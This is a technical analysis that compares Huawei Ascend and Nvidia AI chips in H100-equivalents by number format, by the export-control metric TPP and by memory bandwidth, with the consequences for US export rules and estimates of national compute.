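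INT8 values are evenly spaced from −128 to 127. In the FP8 variant that developers most often use for a model's weights, values are close together near zero and further apart away from it, up to a maximum of 448. The largest FP8 value is about 230,000 times the smallest positive one, compared with 127 times in INT8.

Suppose the numbers in one layer of a model go up to 100. Software for INT8 would multiply them all by 1.27, so that 100 becomes 127, and round to whole numbers. 90 then converts back to 89.8, but 0.3 becomes zero. FP8 would store the same two values as 88 and 0.3125. INT8 is more accurate for the large value but loses the small one.

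This is a problem for language models because a few of the numbers passing through them are often much larger than the rest. An outlier stretches the scale for all the numbers that share it, so the ordinary values are rounded to just a few steps. A chip without FP8 needs software to prevent this.

Zuo and colleagues describe how they converted DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to INT8 for the 910C. They use INT8 for the large matrix multiplications and keep 16 or 32 bits for sensitive steps, such as the ones that decide which parts of the model process a token. Each token's data gets its own scale, as does each output channel of the weights, so an outlier affects fewer of its neighbours. Before rounding, they apply transformations that spread extreme values more evenly. They also search for the scaling factor s that does the least damage:

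s* = the s that minimizes ‖Q(W·s)(s⁻¹·X) − W·X‖

Here W stands for the weights, X for the layer's input, and Q for rounding to INT8. Multiplying W by s and dividing X by s leaves their product unchanged, so any difference between the two terms comes from rounding. The search runs once, after training and before anyone uses the model, and doesn't slow it down afterwards.

The conversion seems to have barely reduced accuracy. Zuo and colleagues compared the INT8 model with DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. The INT8 model scored up to 0.73 percentage points lower on eleven of them and up to 2.1 points higher on the other five. Differences this small look mostly like noise. The result covers one model, and most of the authors work for Huawei, which sells the chip, but it is good evidence that INT8 can replace FP8 for running a large model.

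Training is harder to do in INT8 because it also requires gradients, the numbers that determine how much to change each weight. Their sizes span many orders of magnitude and shift during training, so a scale fixed in advance would stop fitting them. FP8 training also needs scaling, but FP8's wider range leaves more room for error. Developers seldom train large models in INT8, and on a chip without FP8 they normally use BF16, which runs at half the INT8 rate.

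An H100 that trains in FP8 won't be twice as fast as one that trains in BF16. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) explains that the chip adds up 8-bit products in a register that holds only 14 bits. When a calculation needs more precision, software has to hand partial sums to the chip's slower general-purpose cores. Programmers can do this for only one in four instructions, which reduces the slowdown but doesn't remove it.

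### Three answers for the 910C

With Huawei's system total as the source for the 16-bit rate, the 910C converts as follows:

| Comparison | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 against FP8 | 1,562 ÷ 1,979 | 0.79 |
| 16-bit against 16-bit | 781 ÷ 989 | 0.79 |
| 16-bit against FP8 | 781 ÷ 1,979 | 0.39 |

The first two rows must give the same ratio, because the INT8 rate in the table and the H100's 8-bit rate are each twice the corresponding 16-bit rate. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence for 0.79. The results of Zuo and colleagues imply an INT8 peak of about 1,500 TOPS, which gives a slightly lower factor of 0.76.

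**INT8 against FP8** is the right comparison for running models that work well in INT8, at least for prefill, where arithmetic is the limit. Zuo and colleagues use it, since their efficiency figure for the H100 implies a peak of 1,977 TFLOPS, which is the chip's FP8 rate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses the same comparison and gives Nvidia's H200 32% more processing power than the 910C. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a 910C is worth 0.76 H100e. Tom's Hardware, however, describes the 910 series' older formats as good enough for training but heavy for inference by modern standards.

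**Comparing 16-bit speeds on both chips** suits training when developers would use 16 bits on either chip. In December 2025, IFP called FP8 the leading format for training but said that adoption was still at an early stage and that developers trained most models in 16 bits. The H100's FP8 mode brings no advantage for those models.

**16-bit against FP8** applies when a developer would train in FP8 on an H100 but has to use BF16 on a 910C. The resulting factor of 0.39 is a lower limit because FP8 speeds up only part of the work. If an H100 spends 80% of its BF16 training time on multiplications that FP8 can do twice as fast, switching to FP8 cuts the total time to 60%. The H100 is then 1.67 times as fast, and the 910C's factor falls from 0.79 to 0.47 instead of 0.39.

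A reader who sees only "0.39 H100e" cannot tell whether the analyst intended this comparison or mistakenly divided by the H100's sparse 16-bit rate.

### The 950 reverses the ranking

The 950 has native FP8 and FP4 but less arithmetic hardware than the 910C. Huawei's white paper gives its best version 36 active cores, whereas the 910C has 48 or 50. The ranking of the two chips therefore depends on the format:

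| Comparison | 910C | 950DT, top grade | Chip worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 8-bit rate against the H100's | 0.79 | 0.52 | 910C |
| 16-bit against 16-bit | 0.79 | 0.55 | 910C |
| Best floating-point rate of 8 bits or more against the H100's FP8 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 950DT |

Replacing 910Cs with the same number of 950DTs would reduce peak arithmetic by about a third for a company that runs its models in INT8 on the 910Cs, but increase it by about a third for one that trains in BF16 on the 910Cs and moves to FP8 on the 950DTs. Neither figure accounts for the 950DT's faster memory.

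So a fall in H100e per chip from one generation to the next shows that the 950's advantage in arithmetic depends on FP8, not that Huawei's chips got worse for every purpose. A model that already runs well in INT8 gains no speed from FP8, because the white paper lists the same rate for the 950PR in both formats.

In its estimate for 2026, Epoch AI divides each Ascend chip's peak by an Nvidia chip's peak in the same format, using 16-bit for the 910C and 8-bit for the 950. It then adds the results, which treats 16-bit and 8-bit work as interchangeable. That is reasonable for inference, where the 910C can use INT8 instead, but it overstates the 910C's contribution when estimating how much FP8 training China could do.

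### The 950PR that customers can buy

All these factors depend on which version of the 950 Huawei ships. The Atlas 350 card, the first product with a 950PR, uses a version with 28 active cores that is about a fifth slower in FP8 than the chip Huawei announced.

| Specification | Announced | 950PR with 32 cores | Atlas 350 card, 28 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (TFLOPS) | 1,000 | 919 | 804 |
| FP4 (TFLOPS) | 2,000 | 1,784 | 1,561 |
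| 16-bit (TFLOPS) | – | 486 | 425 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 112 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| H100e in FP8 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Epoch AI counts every 950 as 1 PFLOPS, so its total for 2026 would be somewhat lower if Huawei sold most 950PRs in the 28-core version. Epoch AI also compares the announced chip with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which has the same 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and the same memory bandwidth. The Atlas 350 reaches only 78% of that FP4 rate.

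The card's rates don't double exactly from one format to the next. Twice 425 is 850, but the FP8 rate is 804. The reason is that Huawei again adds the matrix and vector units together, and only the matrix units speed up with shorter formats. Rates of 379 TFLOPS for the matrix units at 16 bits and 46 for the vector units reproduce the whole column:

- 16-bit: 379 + 46 = 425
- FP8: 2 × 379 + 46 = 804
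- FP4: 4 × 379 + 46 = 1,562, against a published 1,561

Without the vector units, the 950PR card's FP8 rate is 758 TFLOPS, or 0.38 H100e. Xue and colleagues also report 758 TFLOPS for the matrix units of a whole 910C at 16 bits. Counted this way, the 950PR has no advantage in peak arithmetic even when it uses FP8 and the 910C has to use 16 bits. The top-grade 950DT's advantage in this comparison therefore doesn't extend to the 950PR, the first 950 that customers could buy.

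### FP4 and the B300

Four-bit formats affect the conversion more, because chips differ more in how much speed they gain from them. FP4 is about twice as fast as FP8 on the 950 and Nvidia's B200, but three times as fast on the B300.

The B300's server and rack versions have different peak rates, which are easy to mix up. The specifications in IFP's report for an eight-chip server work out to 4.5 PFLOPS per chip in FP8 and 13.5 in FP4. The same report gives 5 and 15 PFLOPS for the GB300, the version Nvidia builds into rack-sized systems. Dividing the server version's FP4 rate by the rack version's FP8 rate gives a ratio of 2.7, instead of the correct ratio of 3 for either version.

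With the server version of the B300 as the reference, a top-grade 950DT equals 0.23 of a B300 in FP8 and 0.15 in FP4. The ratio falls by a third because moving from FP8 to FP4 doubles the Huawei chip's peak rate but triples Nvidia's. Both ratios follow the rule of using the same format for both chips, so the analyst still has to choose the format that suits the work.

The 910C fares worse because it has no 4-bit mode. Patel and colleagues put each 910C at one third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. That ratio is correct for a B200 when both chips run at 16 bits, and also when the 910C runs INT8 and the B200 runs FP8. If the B200 could do the same work in FP4 while the 910C had to use INT8, the 910C would be worth about one sixth of a B200.

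The H100 has no 4-bit rate, so converting FP4 rates into H100e means comparing across formats. Dividing the 950DT's 2,007 TFLOPS in FP4 by the H100's 1,979 in FP8 gives 1.01 H100e, which makes the two chips look about equal. The same method raises a B300 from 2.3 to 6.8 H100e. These numbers would be fair if FP4 did the job as well as FP8, because owners of newer chips would then use FP4, while H100 owners would have to use FP8.

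In December 2025, IFP argued that this was still rare. Developers who stored a model's weights in 4 bits often still did the arithmetic in 8 bits. An H100 can do that too, because software can expand the weights to 8 bits after the chip has fetched them. Fetching weights is usually what limits decode speed, so the H100 gets most of the benefit of 4-bit weights there without FP4 arithmetic. Fast FP4 arithmetic speeds up prefill, but only when the weights and the data they multiply are both in 4 bits. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS mixes 4-bit weights with longer formats, so the chip has to use its slower modes.

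There was even less evidence for training. Nvidia had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, without a significant loss of quality. But IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, and industry experts told it that it was an open question whether pure 4-bit training would work. Nvidia's result also wouldn't automatically carry over to Huawei's 950, which supports MXFP4. In that format 32 numbers share a scaling factor, compared with 16 in NVFP4, so an outlier makes more of the other numbers less precise.

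### A US lead of 21 or 49 times

IFP's estimate of how much more AI computing power the United States would gain than China from chips produced in 2026 depends on number format. Assuming no exports of advanced chips to China and no smuggling, IFP puts the US advantage at 21 times if everyone calculates in FP8 and at 49 times if American companies make full use of FP4. In an earlier report, IFP used the measure in US export rules and gave a single figure of 31 times.

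IFP measures both countries' chips in B300s running in FP8. When it switches to FP4, each B300 counts as three FP8 B300s, but the US advantage grows by a factor of only 2.3, presumably because other chips gain less. For example, the B200's rate doubles, and IFP notes that Google's and Amazon's chips do not support 4-bit training.

China's total stays the same in IFP's calculation because IFP assumed that Huawei's chips cannot calculate in 4 bits. That was true of the 910C, the best Ascend on sale when IFP published, but not of the 950, which makes up most of Huawei's output for 2026. The higher figure therefore counts FP4 performance for American chips but not for the Chinese chips that support it.

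Epoch AI's mix of Ascends for 2026 gives an idea of how much this matters. The 950s account for about 540,000 of its 880,000 H100e, and the 910Cs for the rest. Counting the 950s in FP4 doubles their contribution and raises the total by a factor of 1.6. If all of China's output rose by the same factor, IFP's 49 would fall to about 30. This correction is rough because IFP used its own production estimates and other Chinese chips may not support FP4. It suggests that most of the gap between 21 and 49 comes from treating the two sides differently, and the rest from the B300's larger FP4 gain and the 910Cs still in production.

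Analysts should use the same number format for both chips, or explain why they don't by naming the work and the format each chip would use for it. For example, readers can check the claim that a 910C is worth 0.39 H100e for training that an H100 could do entirely in FP8 and a 910C must do in BF16, but they can't check the 0.39 figure without those details.

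## Converting by total processing performance, the US export-control measure

Like analysts, the officials who write US export rules have to compare chips that calculate in different number formats. They multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation and call the product total processing performance, or TPP. For Ascend chips, TPP gives almost the same conversion factors as the 8-bit method, but for Nvidia's B300 it gives a figure 50% higher.

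### How the rule defines TPP

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled AI chips under export classification 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry, with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

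MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C) that a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Chipmakers count each one as two operations, so the TOPS or TFLOPS figure on the datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. A 910B rated at 320 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats therefore has a TPP of 320 × 16 = 5,120. Doubling the datasheet figure again would wrongly give 10,240.

The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit value counts as an 8-bit operation. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. Sparse rates don't count. The rates are the highest the manufacturer claims, so an exporter can classify a chip from its brochure without testing it.

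The definition treats integer and floating-point operations alike. In the rule's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations or 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. TPP therefore gives the 910C's INT8 rate and the H100's FP8 rate the same weight, even though INT8 is harder to use for training.

Most AI chips perform twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so a limit on operations alone would cover a chip in one format but not in another. A limit of 500 trillion operations per second, for instance, would cover the chip in the example at 8 bits but not at 16. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the doubling, so one threshold works for both formats.

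### The calculation for each chip

The table applies the formula to the specifications given earlier, using the server version of the B300. The last two columns divide by the H100's TPP and by its 8-bit rate.

| Chip | Calculation with the highest result | TPP | H100e by TPP | H100e by 8-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, most quoted rate | 320 × 16 | 5,120 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910C | 781 × 16 | 12,496 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
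| Ascend 950PR in the Atlas 350 card | 425 × 16 | 6,800 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Ascend 950DT, top grade | 547 × 16 | 8,752 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 2.27 |

Disagreements about a chip's specifications lead to different TPP figures. For the four 910B models for which CSET found ratings, TPP ranges from 4,480 (280 × 16) to 6,400 (400 × 16). The 910C's TPP is between 12,000 and 12,800, depending on the source.

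The 950DT seems to have three different values. Its published rates give 8,752 at 16 bits, 8,272 at 8 bits and 8,028 at 4 bits, while the round figures Huawei announced give 8,000. As with the Atlas 350 card, the vector units explain the differences. The published rates fit 487 TFLOPS for the matrix units at 16 bits and 60 for the vector units. The rule calculates a TPP for each processing unit before adding them up, and if the vector units always work at 16 bits, all three formats then agree:

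- 16-bit: 487 × 16 + 60 × 16 = 8,752
- 8-bit: 974 × 8 + 60 × 16 = 8,752
- 4-bit: 1,948 × 4 + 60 × 16 = 8,752

Excluding the vector units makes the comparison with the H100 fairer. The 950DT then has a TPP of 7,792 and is worth 0.49 H100e by both TPP and the 8-bit method. With the same correction, both methods give 0.38 for the Atlas 350 card. The two methods are therefore the same conversion for the Ascend line, so reporting both provides no more evidence than reporting one.

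### Where the format problem remains

TPP prevents the common mistake of comparing rates at different precisions without adjusting for bit length. Dividing the 910C's 16-bit rate by the H100's FP8 rate gives 0.39, but multiplying each rate by its bit length first gives (781 × 16) ÷ (1,979 × 8) = 0.79.

For FP8 training, though, 0.39 is more accurate, because TPP fully counts the 910C's eight extra bits, which bring little benefit there. TPP also ranks the 910C well above the 950DT, even though the 950DT has the higher peak rate for this work.

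McGuire notes that both versions of the 950 have a lower TPP than the 910C and concludes that Huawei's best chips are getting worse, possibly because SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips. The inference about manufacturing is reasonable, but TPP can't show that the 950 is worse for its users, because it doesn't count native FP8 support as an advantage and leaves out memory.

The B300 causes a different problem because its rate triples from FP8 to FP4 instead of doubling. Its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 in FP8 and 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 in FP4, and the rule uses the higher figure. Nvidia's B200, whose rate doubles, has a TPP of about 36,000 in both formats. By TPP, a B300 therefore counts as 1.5 B200s, even for a customer who runs everything in FP8, where the two chips have the same peak speed.

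The ratio between the B300 and the 910C doesn't correspond to any particular job:

| Comparison | B300 ÷ 910C |
|---|---|
| FP8 on the B300, INT8 on the 910C | 2.9 |
| TPP | 4.3 |
| FP4 on the B300, INT8 on the 910C | 8.6 |

McGuire's statement that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones also depends on FP4. At FP4, the rack version of the B300 has a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, which is 4.8 times the 910C's. At FP8, the ratio would be 3.2. McGuire writes in an appendix that TPP doesn't capture the benefits of FP8 and FP4 and that including them would widen the American lead. This is right for FP8 but only partly right for FP4, because his fivefold gap already includes the 50% that FP4 adds to the B300's TPP.

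The formula also gives unreliable results when a chip's specifications are doubtful. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has a TPP of 512 × 8 = 4,096 by its reported INT8 rate and 345 × 16 = 5,520 by its reported 16-bit rate. Taken literally, the rule would require the higher figure, but McGuire puts the chip at 80% of Nvidia's older A100, or about 4,000, which fits the INT8 figure.

### The thresholds and where they came from

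The first version of the controls, in October 2022, already multiplied a chip's operations per second by the bit length of each operation. McGuire describes its aim as stopping exports to China of any chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800.

The 2022 rule also had a test for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower connections. One was the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and therefore has the same TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

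In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the technical criteria with simpler ones. Companies had complained that only a few specialists could understand the original rule. The new version dropped interconnect speed. According to CSET, it sorts chips by total performance, performance density and whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres.

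Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with non-planar transistors count, which in practice means those from the more advanced production processes. The thresholds are:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
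| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density test stops companies from getting around the TPP limit with smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958 and fall below the limit. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay the same. No die can be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so that density is at least 18, which would still put each quarter in the stricter class.

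Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the level at which a density of 1.6 would make it subject to controls. To stay below the remaining density limit of 3.2, it needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres, which is close to the manufacturing maximum. Huawei's slowest 910B, with a TPP of 4,480, would also pass the first test. But if about 80 dies fit on a wafer, as CSIS estimates, each measures roughly 670 square millimetres. The resulting density of about 6.7 would put the chip in the same class as the H100.

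These thresholds are still in force. The latest amendment took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists changes to the destinations that require a licence but none to the TPP limits.

### The ceilings for case-by-case licences

A chip above the thresholds needs a licence to go to China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused until January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit covers all traffic between the chip and its memory, whether the memory is HBM inside the package or cheaper chips beside it.

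The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is much closer to the TPP limit. It does arithmetic at the same rate as the older MI300X, which gives it a TPP of 1,307 × 16 = 20,912. The B300 exceeds both limits.

Because TPP is the highest result over all formats, a single format can decide whether a chip qualifies. A chip with half the B300's arithmetic performance would have a TPP of 18,000 in FP8 and 27,000 in FP4, so its FP4 mode alone would put it over the ceiling. Nvidia's proposed Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, was reportedly such a chip. It would also have failed because the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States.

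Exporters have to show that the TPP they send to China is at most half of what they have shipped to American customers. The limit applies to each product separately. Every H200 has the same TPP, so exporters can send China at most one H200 for every two they have shipped to American customers.

An independent laboratory in the United States also has to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed of a sample from each shipment. Analysts who weigh H200 exports against Huawei's production are therefore comparing a verified specification with one that Huawei has only claimed. The claimed figure depends on which of the chip's units Huawei counts. Including the vector units, as Huawei has done since the 910B, would have raised the original 910's TPP from 5,120 to 5,440 without any change in the hardware.

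### From single chips to national totals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed TPP to classify individual chips, but it also sums TPP across chips. Licensing instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile require applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in an item and state the total. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave many countries a TPP allocation, and under BIS guidance most approved licences would have used part of the host country's allocation. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November.

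The same November rule also requires exporters to get a licence before supplying data centres anywhere in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit covers a single site or several sites that operate as one network. It equals about 758 H100s or 222 B300s. In FP8, the H100s would deliver 1.5 million TFLOPS and the B300s 1 million. A data centre that works in FP8 therefore reaches the limit with a third less usable computing power if it uses B300s instead of H100s.

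Analysts use the measure for whole countries. McGuire multiplies each chip's TPP by the number produced, because he considers total computing power the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production. He argues that quantity and quality both matter because training the largest models requires pooling enormous numbers of chips. The brokerage Bernstein also adds up chips by TPP. IFP did the same for its earlier estimate of a 31-fold US advantage. That estimate falls between IFP's later estimates for FP8 and FP4, as expected, because a B300's TPP is equivalent to 1.5 times its FP8 rate.

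Total processing performance (TPP) is practical for this conversion because anyone can calculate it from public specifications, and the result is in the same unit as the legal limits. McGuire's sums are also easy to check. He writes that 300,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590s would have 12% of the computing power of 800,000 910Cs. At about 4,000 TPP each, the 590s total 1.2 billion TPP, while the 910Cs total 10 billion.

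Another of McGuire's comparisons is harder to reproduce. He equates the 35,000 GB300s that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates with half of Huawei's 2025 output, using his high estimate of 800,000 chips. At 60,000 TPP each, the GB300s total 2.1 billion TPP, or about a fifth of that output. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two B300 packages, and the share rises to 42% if each GB300 is one of those modules. Converting by TPP is as prone to this kind of counting error as any other method.

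Adding up TPP also leaves out much of what makes a stock of chips useful. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, so replacing a million H100s with H200s would leave a country's total unchanged, even though each H200 reads its memory 43% faster. The omission matters even more for the H20, which is strong in inference.

Total TPP also ignores how chips are connected. Huawei's system of 384 910Cs has a combined TPP of 4.8 million, the same as 303 H100s. The same chips split into 48 separate eight-chip servers would have the same total but would be far less useful for training a large model. In its limit on remote computing, BIS adds up chips at different sites only if a network joins them, whereas a national total includes chips whether or not they are connected.

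TPP also doesn't measure software or reliability. McGuire acknowledges this and expects real tests to favour Nvidia more than TPP does, because DeepSeek put the 910C at 60% of Nvidia's performance although the chip has about 80% of the TPP.

Forecasts of Huawei's growth are especially sensitive to the choice of measure. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and then two million 950s in 2027. The number of chips doubles, but at 8,000 TPP per 950, total TPP rises only 56%, from 10.2 billion to 16 billion. Developers who train in FP8 on the 950 and in BF16 on the 910C would get 2.2 times as much peak computing power from the 2027 chips as from the 2026 chips.

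## Converting by memory bandwidth and inference capacity

Comparing chips by memory bandwidth instead of TPP accounts for the H200's advantage over the H100. It also raises the 910C's conversion factor slightly and more than doubles the 950DT's.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip on a given job. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends it for judging how well hardware and workloads suit each other. The model takes the lower of two limits:

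attainable speed = the lesser of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A graph of attainable speed against operations per byte (also called operational intensity) looks like a roof, rising in a straight line to the chip's peak speed and then staying flat.

Decoding with 16-bit weights takes one operation per user for each byte read from memory, so the number of operations per byte equals the batch size, the number of users the chip serves at once. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a 910C to 3.2 TFLOPS per user in the batch and an H100 to 3.35. The 910C reaches its 16-bit peak of 781 TFLOPS at 244 users, and the H100 reaches its peak of 989 TFLOPS at 295.

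Suppose both chips run a model with 30 billion parameters, which needs 60 billion operations per token and 60 GB of memory for its weights:

| Users at once | 910C (TFLOPS) | H100 (TFLOPS) | 910C (tokens/s) | H100 (tokens/s) | 910C in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51 | 54 | 853 | 893 | about 0.95 |
| 270 | 781 | 905 | 13,017 | 15,075 | 0.86 |
| 512 | 781 | 989 | 13,017 | 16,483 | 0.79 |

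With 16 users, memory limits both chips, and each uses less than 7% of its peak arithmetic rate. With 512 users, arithmetic limits both. Between 244 and 295 users, the 910C has reached its peak while the H100 can still speed up. An 8-bit format would leave these two thresholds unchanged, because it doubles both the operations per byte and the peak rate.

These figures cover only the weights. For each token, the chip also has to read each conversation's stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache. Users share the weights but each has a separate cache, so memory capacity limits how many users a chip can serve. If each cache is half a gigabyte, an H100 with 80 GB has room for 40 users alongside the weights, and a 910C with 128 GB has room for 136.

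For the same model, one 910C is worth between 0.8 and 2.0 H100s, depending on how fast each user must receive tokens. With its memory full, the H100 reads 80 GB in each round, which takes 24 milliseconds and generates one token for each user. It produces about 1,700 tokens per second in total, or 42 per user. The 910C takes 40 milliseconds to read its full 128 GB and produces 3,400 tokens per second, or 25 per user, so it is worth two H100s on total output. But if every user must get 42 tokens per second, the 910C can read only 76 GB per round. That is enough to serve 32 users, which makes it worth 0.8 H100s.

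Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which makes decode even more dependent on memory. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, or experts. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a 910C has to process about 7,800 tokens at once for the average expert to receive 244. No single chip has enough memory for that many conversations. Operators can spread the experts over many chips and pool their users, but the chips then have to exchange data constantly, and the links between them become a third possible limit.

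### Bandwidth factors for each chip

The bandwidth factor in the table is each chip's memory bandwidth divided by the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The last column gives that factor divided by the factor for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e by bandwidth | H100e by 8-bit rate | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.8–1.6 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.8–1.6 |
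| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | about 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.4–1.6 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.41–0.46 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.41–0.52 | 2.3–2.9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.15 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 1.05 |

A single conversion factor for each model is still rough. Shan and Patel (2026), in the SemiAnalysis report *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different core counts and different memory, some probably only for testing. They explain that Huawei sorts both its compute dies and its memory by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute, whereas Nvidia sorts only the compute. The 950PR they tested had 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The Atlas 350 card also has 28 cores but only 112 gigabytes, so an analyst can't infer a chip's memory from its core count.

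Huawei's 950DT also compares better with Nvidia's B300 on price when measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Epoch AI puts a B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT, which has no authoritative price. At those prices, both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar, while the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. A company that mainly needs decode could therefore find the Huawei chip competitive on paper.

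### The H20 against the 910B

Of the chips in the table, Nvidia's H20 gains the most when the conversion uses memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. The export thresholds did not limit memory, so Nvidia could cut arithmetic speed to stay below them and keep the memory fast. The H20 has 15% of the H100's 8-bit throughput but 19% more memory bandwidth.

Converting by memory bandwidth instead of TPP reverses the H20's ranking against the 910B. By TPP, an H20 equals 0.46 of a 910B, using the 910B's most quoted rate. By bandwidth, it equals 2.5, because it moves 4.0 terabytes per second and most versions of the 910B move 1.6. A hundred thousand H20s count as 15,000 H100e by TPP and 119,000 by bandwidth. The same number of 910Bs counts as about 32,000 H100e by TPP and 48,000 by bandwidth.

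The roofline model gives the point at which the ranking flips. In 16-bit arithmetic, with 148 TFLOPS for the H20 and 320 for the 910B, the two chips can attain:

| Operations per byte | H20 (TFLOPS) | 910B (TFLOPS) | H20 ÷ 910B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 148 | 96 | 1.5 |
| 92.5 | 148 | 148 | 1.0 |
| 200 or more | 148 | 320 | 0.46 |

Decode for a few dozen users performs few enough operations per byte that the H20 is faster. The 910B is faster for prefill and most training, which perform far more than 200 operations per byte.

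A real request includes both prefill and decode, so the better chip depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. For one user of the 30-billion-parameter model, ignoring the KV cache, a prompt of 4,000 tokens and an answer of 500 would take the H20 about 9 seconds (1.6 for prefill and 7.5 for decode) and the 910B about 20 (0.75 for prefill and 19 for decode). With a prompt of 40,000 tokens and an answer of 100, the H20 would take about 18 seconds and the 910B about 11. A company that summarizes long documents could therefore reasonably prefer the 910B, while one that runs a chatbot could prefer the H20.

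### Two estimates that use both measures

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecasts that the chips China acquires in 2026 will be equivalent to about 320,000 B300s for training and about 670,000 for inference. Both numbers describe the same chips, which can't train models and serve users at the same time, so adding them would count every chip twice.

The second total is 2.1 times the first because the chips available to China are closer to the B300 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic throughput. An H200, for example, has 60% of a B300's bandwidth but 44% of its FP8 throughput and 29% of its TPP. A 950DT has half of a B300's bandwidth and less than a quarter of its FP8 throughput. Using the training total for inference would roughly halve Grunewald's estimate of China's inference capacity, and using the inference total for training would roughly double the estimate of its training capacity.

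Epoch AI uses both measures to estimate how much Huawei could produce with Chinese-made HBM alone. In 2026, that memory is enough for about 240,000 units of the 950DT, which equal 0.3 million H100e by bandwidth but only about 0.12 million by 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable HBM each company has and what its chips do with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
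|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| **Total compute** | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total bandwidth** | 71 times | 32 times |

Apart from rounding, each total equals the HBM figure multiplied by the matching figure per gigabyte. Nvidia's bandwidth advantage in 2026 comes entirely from having more memory, because Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte.

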